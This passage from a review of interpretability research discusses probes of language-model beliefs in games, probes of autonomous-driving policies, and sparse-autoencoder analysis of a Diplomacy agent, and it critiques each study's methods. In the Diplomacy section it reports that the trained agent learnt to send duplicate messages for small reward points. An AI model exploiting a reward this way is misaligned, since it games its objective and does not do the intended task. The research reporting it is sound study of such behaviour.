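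The researchers see this as a drift away from rational updating. But the network might store the proportion of rounds in which the opponent played A. One more action changes that proportion by at most $1/t$ in round $t$, so a linear probe that reads it would show shrinking updates even if the network stored the proportion exactly. If the researchers used one probe for all rounds, fitting a separate probe for each round would help distinguish these explanations.

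In about 95% of the matrix games, playing the best action given the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama 3.1 70B, acting on the decoded belief would have obtained 96.2% of the possible improvement.

This is strong evidence of poor play, but only partly evidence of a failure to use beliefs. With random payoffs, one action is better against both of the opponent's actions in half of all games, so the player needs no belief about the opponent. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A player who always assumed that the opponent was equally likely to choose A or B would choose correctly in all of these games. Separate results for games in which the best action depends on the opponent's action would isolate the use of beliefs.

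The models also favoured the letter A. When A was the best response, they often gave it a probability above 90%, but they gave B a much lower probability when B was best. They still favoured A after the researchers swapped the labels. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced this bias but didn't reliably increase payoffs.

Steering the activations along the probes' directions had only a modest effect. In the matrix games, it moved the models' choices towards the expected ones in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, it did no better than chance for one of the models. Weak steering effects are hard to interpret, so the payoff comparison is better evidence of the gap.

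Probing requires access to a model's activations, so the probed models date from 2024 and 2025. In behavioural tests, which don't require that access, the newer GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap returned in games with three.

### Driving with and without human examples

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest match to Hammersborg and Strümke's proposal. The researchers trained one driving policy to imitate recorded human driving and another by self-play. The self-play policy starts from random parameters and learns from rewards in a simulator, although human recordings supply the traffic scenes. The researchers also tested SMART, an existing design that learns from recordings to predict how several vehicles will move.

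Linear probes predicted where a nearby vehicle would be in one, two, three and four seconds. The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, so a vehicle travelling at 45 km/h crosses about one square per second. They report each probe's *gain*, which is its F1 score minus that of a probe fitted to the raw input.

| Policy | Training scenes | Reached goal | Hit a vehicle | Gain, 1 second ahead | Gain, 4 seconds ahead |
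|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100 | 30% | 18.3% | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Imitation | 10,000 | 62% | 7.3% | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| Imitation | 80,000 | 59% | 7.3% | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| Self-play | 100 | 49% | 9.1% | 0.049 | 0.057 |
| Self-play | 1,000 | 88% | 6.0% | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Self-play | 10,000 | 99% | 2.3% | 0.056 | −0.008 |

The self-play policy kept improving between 1,000 and 10,000 scenes, but its activations stopped being better than the raw input for predicting traffic four seconds ahead. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the policy concentrates on the near future. They also note that self-play traffic is easier to predict from the raw input, which could reduce the activations' advantage even if the network represented other vehicles just as well.

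The probes' absolute accuracy is low. For the imitation policy, F1 stays below 0.10 for nearby vehicles but exceeds 0.50 for the car's own future position. The published list of inputs includes other vehicles' goals but not their positions, which may be a mistake. If the policies do receive those goals, the probes' task is much easier than predicting real traffic.

The probes' predictions shifted clearly towards the squares around the car only in the last second before a collision. Jeon and colleagues conclude that both policies detect the dangerous vehicle too late. This is plausible, but a vehicle about to hit the car is also very close to it, so a probe that mostly tracked current distance would show the same late shift. The analysis also covers only collisions. Evidence that the shift came earlier in near misses, when the policy avoided the other vehicle, would link late prediction to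 failure much more directly.

**Changing the prediction.** To test whether predictions of other vehicles affect the car's plan, the researchers edited the activations of one nearby vehicle. As in the Sokoban experiments, they added a multiple of the probe's weights. They used the weights for a chosen square, averaged over the four future times. In some scenes, they moved the vehicle's predicted position into the car's path, and in others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. They then used a second probe to decode the car's own plan from a later layer.

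| Policy | Plan avoided a predicted conflict | Plan improved after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Self-play | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The plan often responds to predictions about other vehicles, so a wrong prediction can contribute to a bad plan. But correcting the prediction helped in only 20 of 34 cases. The paper includes a few examples with random labels but doesn't report their success rate, and in the Sokoban experiments random vectors sometimes worked surprisingly often. The researchers also scored the decoded plan, not the car's movements. Running the simulator with the edit in place would show whether the edit prevents collisions.

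Another test removed all the other vehicles from the scenes. Both policies left the road more often, although an empty road should be easier. The policies may have been using traffic to tell where the road goes, which a probe for other vehicles' future positions wouldn't reveal. This behavioural test is as easy to run in a simulator as on a small board.

### Diplomacy: features without concept labels

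Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. No simple program can label a message as a sincere offer or a planned betrayal, so many of the most interesting concepts don't meet Hammersborg and Strümke's condition. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder and had a language model describe its features.

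One study compared two GRPO training runs of a 235-billion-parameter language model, one that improved and one that stalled. The researchers gave the written game records to a different model, Gemma 3, and used an autoencoder to analyse Gemma's activations rather than the agent's. The features therefore describe what the agent wrote and did, and can't reveal anything it represented but didn't express.

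The two runs had similar rewards until batch 9 of 25. From batch 6, a linear classifier using 20 features could distinguish records from the two runs with an AUC of at least 0.8. The difference came almost entirely from one feature, which tracked correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful agent learnt to use that command.

Yan and colleagues present this as an early warning of a bad run. But the classifier only learnt to distinguish two particular runs, and two successful runs might also become distinguishable as the agents develop different habits. Testing the feature on new runs would show whether it predicts failure. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they could have counted successful uses of the command without an autoencoder, though the method has the advantage that nobody had to think of that command beforehand.

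It also revealed that the agent had learnt to send duplicate messages, which earned 0.02 points each, and had begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The researchers hadn't expected either habit, but a simple text search confirmed both.

The researchers tested whether feature descriptions helped language-model judges tell which of two short excerpts came from later in training. Descriptions of groups of features improved the judges' accuracy significantly in 26 of 29 cases. One excerpt in each pair came from text where the feature was active, so a hint such as "this behaviour becomes more common" could have given away the answer. But when the researchers drew both excerpts at random, the average improvement from feature descriptions was similar, at 7 percentage points instead of 8. People had mixed results with 18 descriptions from all the methods. One description raised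 their accuracy by 52 points, and another lowered it by 28.

The researchers also added ten of the discovered behaviours to the instructions of an untrained agent. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, which they report as statistically significant ($t = 2.91$, $p = 0.006$). They describe ten games per condition, but if the published margins are standard deviations, that value of $t$ requires twenty. With ten, $t$ would be about 2.1 and $p$ slightly above 0.05, so confirming the improvement would require more games.
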